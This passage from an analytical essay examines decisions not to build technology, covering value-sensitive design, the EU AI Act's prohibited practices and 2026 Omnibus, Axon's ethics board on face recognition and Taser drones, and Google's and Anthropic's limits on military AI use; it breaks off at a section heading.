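In 2011 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits criticised value-sensitive design for lacking an ethical theory. A team can find out what stakeholders value without learning whether they are right to value it, or what to do when their values conflict. Friedman and Hendry reply that philosophers are unlikely to settle their disagreements soon, that designers have to act in the meantime, and that each project can adopt a theory that suits it. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, used care ethics to assess robots that look after people. Friedman and Hendry add that the method isn't neutral, because its steps nudge designers towards human well-being, dignity and justice.

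This is a good reply for much everyday technology. Under nearly every moral theory, the designer of a web browser should not deceive people about how it tracks them. With autonomous weapons, moral theories differ on the question the team has to decide. A just-war theorist may accept a weapon if it is accurate enough, while a pacifist would reject it however accurate it was. If projects are free to choose their theory, an arms manufacturer running one can choose a theory that permits the weapon.

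In 2012 Alan Borning and Michael Muller asked whose values count in value-sensitive design. Borning had worked on the method with Friedman since 1999. He and Muller worried that it implied too much agreement on universal values, and wanted designers to be open about their own backgrounds and views. Friedman had already published lists of values that often matter in computing, such as privacy, autonomy and accountability. Friedman and Hendry accept that any such list may favour some groups over others, but think designers would find it easier to neglect values altogether without one.

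Reports on value-sensitive design projects now often follow part of Borning and Muller's advice by including a statement of the "researcher stance", which describes who the designers are. A project on the records of the Rwanda tribunal, for instance, described what its North American and Rwandan members each brought to the work. Such statements help readers judge a project's assumptions, but they do not give anyone else a say in the decision. Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that how to deal with differences in power "remains an open question". Amsterdam, for example, correctly identified welfare recipients as stakeholders and listened to their objection, but carried on with its project.

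### Decisions not to build

Friedman and Hendry state the no-build option clearly when they say that a team may decide, after studying the situation, "not to build a new technology or not to intervene". They imagine a team that examines electronic voting machines with no reliable chain of custody and recommends going back to the old mechanical, paper-based system.

The example is hypothetical, but some real projects have used the method to rule things out. One team studying a phone app that let parents monitor teenagers used value dams to identify when the app should not collect certain data or pass them to parents. Another team, looking for ways to secure heart implants, eliminated options that patients found objectionable. Both teams rejected particular features or designs but could still recommend a product.

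Full refusals may be under-reported, as companies rarely publish accounts of products they decided not to make. Friedman and Hendry note that they know little about how industry uses the method. Their defence of the method may also have contributed. They set out to convince sceptics with working examples, so that sceptics would have to argue with "the existence of the built artifacts themselves". This was effective in showing that engineers could design for values, but a team that decides to build nothing has no artefact to show.

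### Acceptance and acceptability

A technology is socially acceptable, in one sense, if people accept it, and morally acceptable if there is good reason to think it right. Van de Poel and Behnam Taebi, philosophers at Delft, have both written about the difference. People may accept a harmful technology because they do not understand it or because the harm falls on others, and they may reject one that would do a great deal of good.

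Reuten appealed to both acceptance and acceptability. The speech mentioned a television programme's survey in which the public did not support the bill, which is evidence about acceptance. The argument from Article 8 concerned acceptability, and would have been just as strong if the survey had shown enthusiasm. The Delft ranking of privacy, consent and correct data shows only what made people more willing to have a meter. It is useful to a company that wants to sell meters, but it can't show that people ought to have them.

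The gap between what the public accepts and what is justified is wider for weapons. Voters may accept an autonomous weapon that their army will use only abroad, because they will never be its targets. A large majority in favour would then be weak evidence that the weapon is justified.

Taebi proposes studying acceptance and acceptability together. Surveys alone miss some moral questions, particularly when risks cross borders or fall on future generations, while ethical analysis alone can miss what affected people know. Taebi's method is wide reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting particular judgements, general principles and background theories until they fit together. This improves on counting opinions, but people who begin with different convictions may still reach different conclusions. Van den Hoven hopes people will accept only morally acceptable digital technologies, and wants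 products to carry honest information about the values that shaped them. This would help buyers, but not people on whom someone else uses the product.

### Value-sensitive AI in 2026

Researchers increasingly apply value-sensitive design to AI. *Designing Value-Sensitive AI* (2026), from the German research institute CAIS, summarises a review of this work by Christina Cociancig and Hendrik Heuer. They found that many studies cite the method without consistently combining all three kinds of investigation. They also found that the relevant stakeholders and values are hard to identify because AI systems vary so much, from single models to large social and technical systems. Because a study can call its system value-sensitive without interviewing anyone, the label is weak evidence that anyone approved of the system, let alone its purpose.

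In Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026), Friedman explains that many engineers feel paralysed when asked to make moral judgements. Value sensitive design offered them a toolkit that they could use quickly and that "would lead to better systems", if not perfect ones. The motto "progress, not perfection" makes the method easier to adopt, but it is more helpful for deciding how to improve a system than whether to have one, since even a bad system can be improved.

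In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) offer a way to reopen the question of whether a system should be built. They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists and a system could learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not yet agreed on any standard. More data about preferences can reduce uncertainty, but people have to deliberate to deal with indeterminacy. The dispute over autonomous weapons is largely a case of indeterminacy, so surveying more people about better designs would not resolve it.

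Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give stakeholders ways to shape a system, and to specify whom it serves, what it is for and how others will hold it to account. Writing down the purpose gives opponents a specific claim to dispute before the design is finished. But the developers who write it usually work for the organisation that wants the system, and stakeholders who can shape the specification may still have no power to reject the system.

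## Europe's AI red lines: from ethics guidelines to prohibited practices

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. Some of them wanted "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, but the final guidelines of April 2019 contained none. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025, including versions of two on the experts' list. Unlike value-sensitive design, which lets a team choose not to build a system, Article 5 applies whatever the team prefers.

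### How the red lines disappeared

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, described the episode to Klöver and Fanta for *No red lines*. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, were assigned to define the red lines. They held several workshops and proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI that operates in disguise, among other things. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines". The final text uses neither that term nor "non-negotiable", and instead discusses "concerns" and tensions between principles that developers should weigh.

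Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Of the group's 52 experts, 23 came from companies and three from lobby associations. Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, co-written by another member, criticises the group for having a business majority, but by this count industry held exactly half the seats.

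Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes a more balanced process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Smuha explains that the experts had to adopt the guidelines by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could have refused to sign and published a dissent, but all 52 signed, including Metzinger. Smuha adds that opinions on the most controversial points often did not split along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. Klöver and Fanta's own reporting partly supports this. Bergmann worked for a company but helped draft the red lines, while two ethicists, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw unless the group dropped a section on long-term risks.

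But the consensus rule favored opponents of red lines, because a red line needed general agreement to get into the text. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but the other 26 members could not have outvoted a united industry half.

The guidelines kept a weaker kind of refusal. They state that when a conflict between principles has no ethically acceptable solution, the system "should not proceed in that form". A developer could conclude that a system should not exist. But the guidelines are voluntary, they leave that judgement to the developer, and the words "in that form" suggest trying another design.

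### Ethics washing, and how to recognise it

Wagner had already criticised the use of ethics as a substitute for binding rules in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018). DataEthics.eu's *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* quotes one of his examples. At a 2018 conference, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. When asked to account for a scandal in which the health data of 1.6 million people had been shared without a legal basis, she blamed the British government.

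In slides for a talk at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In a newspaper article the following month, quoted in Haggstrom's (2019) *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Metzinger wrote that industry cultivates such debates "to buy time". Metzinger also rejected the idea of "trustworthy AI", arguing in extracts published as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* that only people can be trustworthy, and that robust AI would make an untrustworthy government or company more effective at behaving unethically. This argument does not depend on anyone's motives, and it applies the point of the mulching satire to real guidelines.

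Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that companies have used ethics to support self-regulation and to look good. But Bietti thinks critics of this practice often dismiss ethics itself, as though moral philosophy were just corporate ethics boards and public relations. Bietti calls this "ethics bashing" and argues that we need moral reasoning to judge policies, including regulation. This is right, since anyone who demands a red line has to explain why they draw it where they do. Metzinger is not a good example of ethics bashing, though, because the same slides called for binding rules and proposed spending 12.5% of the investment in AI on a European ethics centre and a university network.

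A weak document is poor evidence of ethics washing, because sincere but weak ethics would produce one too. According to AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, critics said that the experts had too little time to deliberate and had met in 14 parallel working groups. These conditions could easily weaken a text without any bad intent. Since Metzinger's definition concerns purpose, the best evidence would be a record of somebody's reasons, such as a message recommending the guidelines because they would postpone a law. Without such records, we can ask whether the people who praised the guidelines also cited them as a reason not to legislate, and whether they changed any practice that was costly to change.

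The evidence against Digitaleurope on the first of these tests is suggestive. Klöver and Fanta report that it saw little need for stricter laws, and that the expert group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines. But an association can sincerely believe that a law is unnecessary, and the suspension was short. The Commission had asked the same experts for policy recommendations, which they delivered in June 2019. According to ALLAI's summary, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, they called for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals and for red lines to be defined. Access Now welcomed both in *More big words on AI, but where are the actions* but complained that the recommendations' overriding aim was to get AI adopted as quickly as possible.

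In response to the charge of ethics washing, Smuha argues that critics should not blame the experts for producing non-binding guidelines, because the Commission had specifically asked for them. The guidelines also state that they are not meant to replace or deter regulation. Such a disclaimer is easy to make, but the Commission did go on to propose a law in 2021. If anyone intended the guidelines to prevent binding rules, the plan failed. Industry members probably did weaken the text, but the published evidence does not show that the whole exercise was ethics washing.

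### What the law did with the list

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The table shows what happened to the four red lines that Klöver and Fanta name.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring citizens | Banned if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated part of life |
| Identifying people by their faces | Banned for police use in real time in public places, with exceptions such as searching for abducted people |
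| AI in disguise | Generally permitted, but people must learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which excludes military systems |

Article 5 also bans harmful manipulation, the harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty, the indiscriminate collection of face images to build recognition databases, and the use of biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation. The other two original bans cover emotion recognition at work or in education and certain predictions of crime. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a provider that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

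### Predicting who will commit a crime

Article 5 prohibits assessing a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or from their traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's preamble connects the ban to the presumption of innocence and lists nationality, debt and type of car among the characteristics that should not be enough to make someone a suspect.

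Suppose a company wants to sell police a score showing how likely each resident is to commit burglary. Its developers could apply the ban as follows:

1. **Does the system assess individual people?** A map of streets where burglaries are likely does not, so it would normally fall outside the ban. This system does.
2. **Does it assess the risk of a criminal offence?** It does. A prediction that somebody will miss a rent payment would not count.
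3. **Does it rely only on profiling or personal traits?** If the score uses age, address, debts and school records, it does, and the company may not sell it for this purpose.
4. **Is it supporting a human assessment that already rests on facts?** If police have found stolen goods in a man's garage, the Act lets them use AI to help assess his involvement, because objective and verifiable facts already link him to a crime.

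The developers cannot save the original product by making it more accurate or equalising its error rates across groups. They can change its task, for example to analysing evidence about known suspects, but then they are building a different system.

The ban's weakness is the word "solely". A company might add a past conviction to its model and argue that the score no longer relies on profiling alone. The Act lists some assessments of reoffending that do not rely solely on profiling as high-risk uses, which are allowed with conditions. A court would presumably ask whether the conviction made a real difference to the score, since otherwise almost any vendor could escape the ban by adding one column of data.

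Amsterdam's Smart Check scored applicants before anyone suspected them, which is close to the banned practice, but it was meant to detect honest mistakes as well as fraud. A similar model today would therefore more likely count as high-risk than as prohibited, even though the Participation Council's objection would apply equally.

### Reading emotions at work

The Act bans emotion recognition systems in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, and the Commission's guidelines apply the same limit to the ban. Physical states such as pain and tiredness do not count as emotions. Developers therefore need to ask what the system infers, from which data, about whom, and why.

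| System | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects anger in call-centre workers' voices to rate their performance | Yes | It infers workers' emotions from biometric data |
| The same software, used only on customers | No, but usually high-risk | Customers are not at work |
| A camera that warns a lorry driver who is falling asleep | No | Tiredness is not an emotion |
| Software that infers employees' moods from the wording of their messages | Probably not | Text alone is not biometric data |

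The preamble gives two reasons for this ban. One is that the technology is unreliable, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The other is the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or between schools and pupils. More accurate software would remove only the first reason, as with police face recognition.

Consent does not lift the ban either, so an employer cannot avoid it by adding a clause to the employment contract. The safety exception is easier to abuse, because an employer might describe general stress monitoring as a safety measure. But the exception is supposed to be narrow, so the employer would need to show a specific danger that the system helps to prevent.

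### High-risk systems: conditions for going ahead

The Act classifies most sensitive uses, including many in policing, hiring and welfare, as high-risk and attaches conditions to them. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties resemble the repairs in the mulching satire, and a provider can meet all of them without asking whether anyone should use the system. The preamble states that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful, so a welfare model could satisfy the Act and still violate privacy or equality law.

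Article 27 adds a fundamental-rights impact assessment. Public bodies must complete one before they first use most high-risk systems, as must private providers of public services and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The organisation describes:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it might harm them;
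- how staff will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems, but does not have to wait for approval.

Article 27 requires an organisation to consider harms, but not to justify the system's purpose or reach a favourable conclusion. In the Dutch assessment that Amsterdam completed, the first question is why the algorithm is needed. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that an organisation unable to plan how to reduce the risks should not use the system, but the final law omits this rule. The law also encourages organisations to involve affected people but does not require it. An organisation that assesses the harms honestly may still decide to stop, especially if staff have to write down a harm that nobody knows how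 to prevent. But a completed form could also legitimise the project, since a reader may take it as proof that the authorities found the use acceptable.

### What changed in 2026

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were both late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission had wanted the start to depend on the standards being ready, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, insisted on fixed dates.

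The postponement includes the rights assessment. Once it applies, organisations can reuse parts of their data-protection assessments and fill in a questionnaire with the help of an automated tool. This may avoid duplicated work, but it also makes the assessment easier to complete without thinking much about the particular system. The Omnibus also lets more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. That could have helped Amsterdam test its model, but it wouldn't have helped the city decide whether to have one.

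The delay makes it matter more whether a system falls just inside or outside a ban. A crime-prediction system that relies solely on profiling is illegal now, but one that does not has another year before the high-risk duties apply. A model of system already on the market when those duties begin generally need not comply until its design changes significantly, although systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline. The bans have no such grace period for older systems.

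The Omnibus also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that creates realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and AI that creates child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led the negotiations, said in the European Parliament's *EP approves simplification measures and "nudifier" app ban* that nudification apps had "the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, mostly women.

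A provider may not market a system intended to produce such material. It also may not market a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material with it, without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The maker of a general image generator can comply by filtering requests, training the model to refuse them and correcting reported misuse, but adding filters cannot make an app for undressing strangers compliant, because a filter that worked would stop the app from doing what it was made to do.

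Under the new law, people who use AI are liable only if they intend to create the prohibited material. The law bans companies from putting a dangerous system on the market, but it does not stop them from developing the technical ability to generate intimate images. The ban therefore applies only after a company has decided to build the system.

### Enforcement so far

Since August 2025, national authorities have had the power to fine companies for breaking the original bans. But the European Union cited delays in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and the bans depend on many of the same authorities. A ban can therefore be legally binding in a country that is still setting up the body meant to enforce it.

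Regulators have also used other powers. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission, the Irish data-protection authority and two British regulators opened formal investigations connected with sexualised AI images, such as those generated by Grok on X. These investigations are evidence that authorities take the harm seriously, but they don't show how well Article 5 works, because they began before the new bans applied and the British regulators do not enforce the AI Act. Companies also lack final guidance on the newest bans. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines the day the bans took effect, which runs until 8 January 2027.

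### Too narrow, too easily avoided or too rigid?

The strongest evidence that the bans are too narrow is that European companies are still allowed to export systems that are illegal within the EU, a practice criticised by EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups. If reading workers' emotions is wrong because it gives employers too much power over them, it is hard to see why this matters only for workers in Europe. EDRi also thinks that the Omnibus as a whole weakened the Act and encouraged industry to lobby for further changes. The two new bans are a point in the Omnibus's favour, but they do not replace the postponed protections.

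Narrow bans are clearer than broad ones. A developer can usually tell that software for rating workers' anger is illegal, whereas a ban on every "unethical" system would leave companies and judges to guess what it covered. But precise wording also makes a ban easier to avoid, because a company can redesign its product to fall just outside it. Sometimes legislators want such a redesign, as when an image generator gains effective safeguards. The ban fails, however, when the company keeps the harmful purpose and changes only the data, for example by inferring workers' moods from their messages instead of their voices. Legislators could reduce this kind of avoidance by defining more bans by what a system does to people rather than how it does it.

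The opposite worry is that a ban will outlast the reasons for it. Emotion recognition might one day become reliable enough to help workers who want it, and Article 5 would still forbid many such uses. However, the Commission must review the list every year, and legislators, who added two bans within about two years of the original Act, could also remove one. Changing the list requires legislation, which is slower than changing a company's usage policy but prevents a company from repealing a ban it finds inconvenient.

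## Axon's ethics board: advice against products and what followed

Companies must obey the EU's bans, but some have voluntarily asked outsiders which products to avoid. In 2018 Axon, which makes Tasers and is the main US supplier of police body cameras, set up a board of experts to advise it on the ethics of its AI products. The board advised against face recognition on body cameras in 2019, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board advised against testing a drone armed with a Taser, and within weeks Axon announced a much larger drone project. By the end of 2025 Axon was also testing face recognition with police in Canada.

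### Advice without a veto

The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the board's purpose as guiding and advising the company, "not to formally approve particular products". By then the board had 11 members, including computer scientists, lawyers, civil-liberties specialists and people with a background in law enforcement. Axon chose the first members, who suggested others. Each could receive $15,000 a year, though some declined the fees for meetings or gave them to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to staff the board. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, was a board member.

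Axon promised to consult the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to explain its algorithms and training data. In return, members signed non-disclosure agreements. They could discuss a technology once Axon had made it public, but not products that never reached production. Members who talked Axon out of an unannounced product therefore could not normally tell anyone, which could hide the board's successes. However, members reported that Axon had agreed every time they wanted to give journalists information that the agreements might have covered.

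Segarra (2018), in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*, reported that more than 40 groups had criticised the board before its first meeting that April. In a letter, they called real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical and warned that a process would have "no legitimacy" if it did not centre people from the most heavily policed communities. Axon had invited civil-liberties and racial-justice advocates to join the board, but most declined, some because of the non-disclosure agreements. The board printed the letter in its report and admitted that its membership was not diverse enough.

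### Why the board refused face recognition

The board assessed a product by describing a possible use, then considering its benefits, its costs and how design might improve the balance. Some proposals failed at the second step because nobody could identify a real benefit, so "do not build" was a possible outcome.

Members discussed three uses of face recognition that they expected to be less controversial than most: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licences, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a "most wanted" list. They gave none of these a simple yes or no. Face recognition might save a driver a trip to the police station, but members did not know how often such trips happened. A list of dangerous fugitives might grow to include everyone with an open warrant, and most US warrants are for minor offences.

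The board's objections differ in what it would take to remove them:

| Objection | What could remove it |
|---|---|
| Body cameras produce too many false matches and missed matches | Better software and cameras |
| Errors are more common for women, young people and people of colour | Equal error rates |
| Nobody has shown how large the benefits are | Evidence from real policing |
| Police may use the product for something else | Technical limits or regulation |
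| The community has not agreed to it | An open, democratic decision |
| Even an accurate system makes it easy to track people's lives | Strict limits on its use, if anything |

The board's main conclusion, based on the first two objections, was that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough" to justify using it on body cameras. The board said Axon should wait at least until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups. Only then would the board return to whether such a use could ever be justified. It also recommended that Axon pay for research to make the algorithms work equally well for everyone, without assuming that Axon would use them. Such research would help remove the main reason for not building the product.

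The civil-rights groups had also complained about errors, but they argued that no safeguard could make the product acceptable, partly because it would discourage people from protesting. Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras* objects that the technology would turn the cameras from a tool for holding police accountable into one for mass surveillance. Both objections, like Nabil Hassein's objection to face recognition, become stronger as the software improves.

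Axon announced on 27 June 2019 that it would not deploy face matching technology. Chief executive Rick Smith said that it raised "serious ethical concerns", according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). But Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras* reported that Smith had already told investors in 2018 that it was too inaccurate for police to act on. Axon had also told the board that none of its staff were building face matching into a product. The board therefore probably did not reverse a decision to go ahead. It did add a public commitment, with published reasons, that others could later use to judge the company.

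### The Taser drone

In a 2019 book, Smith had proposed putting armed drones in schools, according to Fortune (2022). The board spent more than a year reviewing a narrower pilot, in which police would use a Taser-equipped drone only where it might save an officer from having to use a gun. The board voted 8–4 against it. Knowing that Axon might proceed anyway, the members also specified the controls the pilot would need, and they had started work on a public report.

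On 2 June 2022, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a different plan. It wanted to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras whose AI surveillance would help operators respond to an attack. Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the board had never considered the drones as a response to mass shootings. The board had two days' notice of the announcement, according to a Protocol article quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ethics Shock*, and members pleaded with the company to pull back.

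Nine of the board's 12 or 13 members (accounts differ) resigned on 6 June. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had not opposed that narrower plan. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected that constant surveillance would harm communities that were already overpoliced, and that the drone had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings. A better drone might answer the second objection, but not the first. They also said that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them.

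MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Smith defended the announcement as a contribution to public debate about school safety. Axon paused the project within days. The resignations may have contributed to the pause, but the plan was also attracting wider criticism, so we cannot tell how much. The vote alone had not been enough to stop the project. Axon later bought a company that makes military drones, though this does not show that it revived the armed drone for schools.

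### Face recognition comes back

*AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, reports that police in Edmonton, Alberta, began testing face recognition on Axon cameras in December 2025. About 50 officers took part, only in daylight. The software looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged as violent, armed or otherwise risky, and another 724 with serious criminal warrants. Officers did not learn of matches while on patrol, and reviewers checked the results later.

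Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, described the 2019 decision as a pause and said the technology had since become "significantly more accurate". The board's own wording makes "pause" a fair description. But Smith's post included no error rates, and Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can still make face recognition less accurate for darker-skinned people. The board had made equal performance a condition of deployment. Axon can reply that the pilot was a field test rather than a deployment, and that only an outdoor test can show whether the technology meets the condition. Friedman, who had by then left the board, agreed that a pilot was a good idea but wanted Axon to publish its evaluations.

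Suppose the cameras scan 10,000 faces, 70 of which belong to people on the lists, about their share of Edmonton's population. If the software recognises 90% of those 70 people and wrongly matches 1% of everyone else, it produces 63 correct alerts and about 99 false ones. Improving its accuracy so that it wrongly matches only 0.1% would cut the false alerts to about 10. That matters a great deal to the 89 or so people whom the police would no longer mistake for somebody dangerous. But the software would still produce the 63 correct alerts, which trouble anyone who thinks police should not scan faces in the street.

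The board had also wanted communities to decide openly before police adopted the technology. The Edmonton Police Commission reviewed the project in September 2025 and had no objections, because it was only a test. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, her office said the police had not obtained approval, but the police argued that the rules required them only to submit an assessment. They started the trial without waiting for a reply, so her review could not prevent it.

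Smith's case for going ahead relied partly on opinion polls. In one US survey, 78% of adults believed that face recognition could help find missing people, and 74% that it could help solve crimes faster. Smith took such findings to mean that the public generally supports these uses if there are clear guardrails. But people can believe that a technology would help solve crimes and still not want it in every officer's body camera. Treating beliefs about its benefits as evidence of public support comes close to ratification.

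In support of the 2025 trial, Smith also cited Axon's "reputation and practice of pausing when appropriate," which included the 2019 refusal, as a reason why Axon should be the company to explore the technology.

Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that a fault stopped the trial's matching for a week and that police asked to continue into January. In April 2026 the commissioner was still reviewing the project, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). The chair of the police commission expected the police to report before taking any further action. Kate Robertson, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), called the programme probably the riskiest use of algorithmic surveillance she had seen in Canada.

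In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced a new body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and 20% more battery life. The announcement does not mention face recognition, but better hardware could remove a safeguard against its misuse. In 2019 the board noted that short battery life made continuous scanning impossible, so officers would have to start each scan themselves, and a supervisor could be asked to approve it.

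### Is it worth joining such a board?

Critics of company ethics boards say that members lend their credibility to the company whatever they advise. There is good evidence that Axon benefited this way. When Axon accepted the board's advice on face recognition, the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* quoted Friedman as saying that the board "applauds Axon". Since the resignations, Axon has set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it calls independent. Smith mentioned the council's insights when announcing the Edmonton trial, and Axon cited the council again when it launched the new camera. Neither announcement explains what the council advised or whether it could have recommended against the product.

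Members who lend a company credibility can also withdraw it. The nine resignations brought Axon bad publicity, and the members could reveal facts that outside critics did not have, such as the 8–4 vote. The groups that refused to join kept their independence and made the stronger argument against face recognition, but they had no access to Axon's engineers or unreleased plans.

Members also said that they had changed what Axon did, citing the absence of face recognition and Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media. Axon's public statements support the first claim, at least to the extent that Axon delayed face recognition, but the second rests on the members' own account. Members also credited their influence for Axon's support for laws on automatic licence-plate readers. The board had asked for rules that would bind Axon's competitors too, as the title of The ALI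 Adviser's *As Axon Eyes Entry into ALPR Market, Ethics Board Calls for Industry-Wide Regulation* suggests, and had not tried to keep Axon out of that business.

The six-year delay was still useful. It began a year before the larger technology companies restricted sales to police, and it gave legislators time to act, which several US states and dozens of cities did. But the board does not deserve all the credit. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, has also kept face recognition for proactive identification off its body cameras, citing its own ethical principles. Public hostility to the technology may have restrained both companies.

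The charge of ethics washing is harder to support for the early years, when the board found Axon "fastidious" about keeping its promises and the company gave the board all the information it asked for. But the drone announcement showed that Axon would keep such promises only as long as it chose to.

### When advice worked

Axon's own interest best explains the three decisions. In 2019 face recognition was too unreliable to be a good product, so Axon gave up little by following the advice, though Michigan Public (2018) noted that the feature could have helped to sell software subscriptions. In 2022 the advice conflicted with a project that the chief executive had promoted for years, and Axon went ahead until the public reaction made this damaging to the company. By 2025 Smith thought the technology was ready to test, and police were asking for it.

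The board had learned that it could most easily persuade Axon to change or drop a product before design work began, when changes were still cheap. It had that opportunity with face recognition. It also had more than a year to consider the police drone, which shows that early notice is not enough to ensure that Axon accepts advice. It had almost no time to consider the plan for schools.

Publishing the board's advice also helped, but the timing mattered. Axon had to respond publicly to the reasons given in the 2019 report. In 2022 Axon made its announcement before the board had finished its report, so the public learned of the vote only after the company had committed itself. Axon might have been more cautious under a rule that the board would publish its advice before any announcement.

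The threat of resignation is probably an advisory board's strongest sanction, but members can carry it out only once. The threat did not deter Axon from announcing the drone, though the resignations may have helped to stop the drone. After the resignations, the people who had set the conditions for face recognition were no longer on the board to judge whether Axon had met them. In 2025 Friedman had to ask for the evidence through the press.

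In 2019 the Axon AI Ethics Board called on governments to regulate face recognition, saying, "We cannot rely on private companies to regulate themselves entirely." The civil-rights groups had suggested that Axon write limits on use into its contracts and withdraw products from police forces that broke them. Such terms would bind the customer, but Axon would still write them and decide whether to enforce them.

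## Anthropic and the Pentagon: purposes an AI company refuses

An AI company can limit what customers use its products for, but it may then have to refuse a government. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. One court has struck down the first declaration, and another has upheld the second.

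### Google's pledge, 2018 to 2025

Google's employees had raised a similar question eight years earlier, when Google was developing AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon under Project Maven. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned in May. Digital Trends put the number of signatures at more than 4,000. The employees wanted Google to stop the work, not make the software more accurate. Google did not renew the contract.

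In June 2018 Pichai published AI principles. Google promised not to use AI for weapons or to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Won’t Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons*, but said it would keep working with the military in many other areas. It also ruled out surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms.

Google removed these promises in February 2025, explaining that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments which share democratic values should work together (Fortune, 2025). The new text, quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), promises human oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with user goals", social responsibility, and accepted principles of international law and human rights. These principles mostly describe how to do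 things carefully rather than what Google will not do. A system that selects targets for an army can match its user's goals perfectly. International law still limits purposes, but much less specifically than a promise not to build weapons.

The privacy group EPIC called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The pledge had lasted less than seven years, and Google could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement.

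### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

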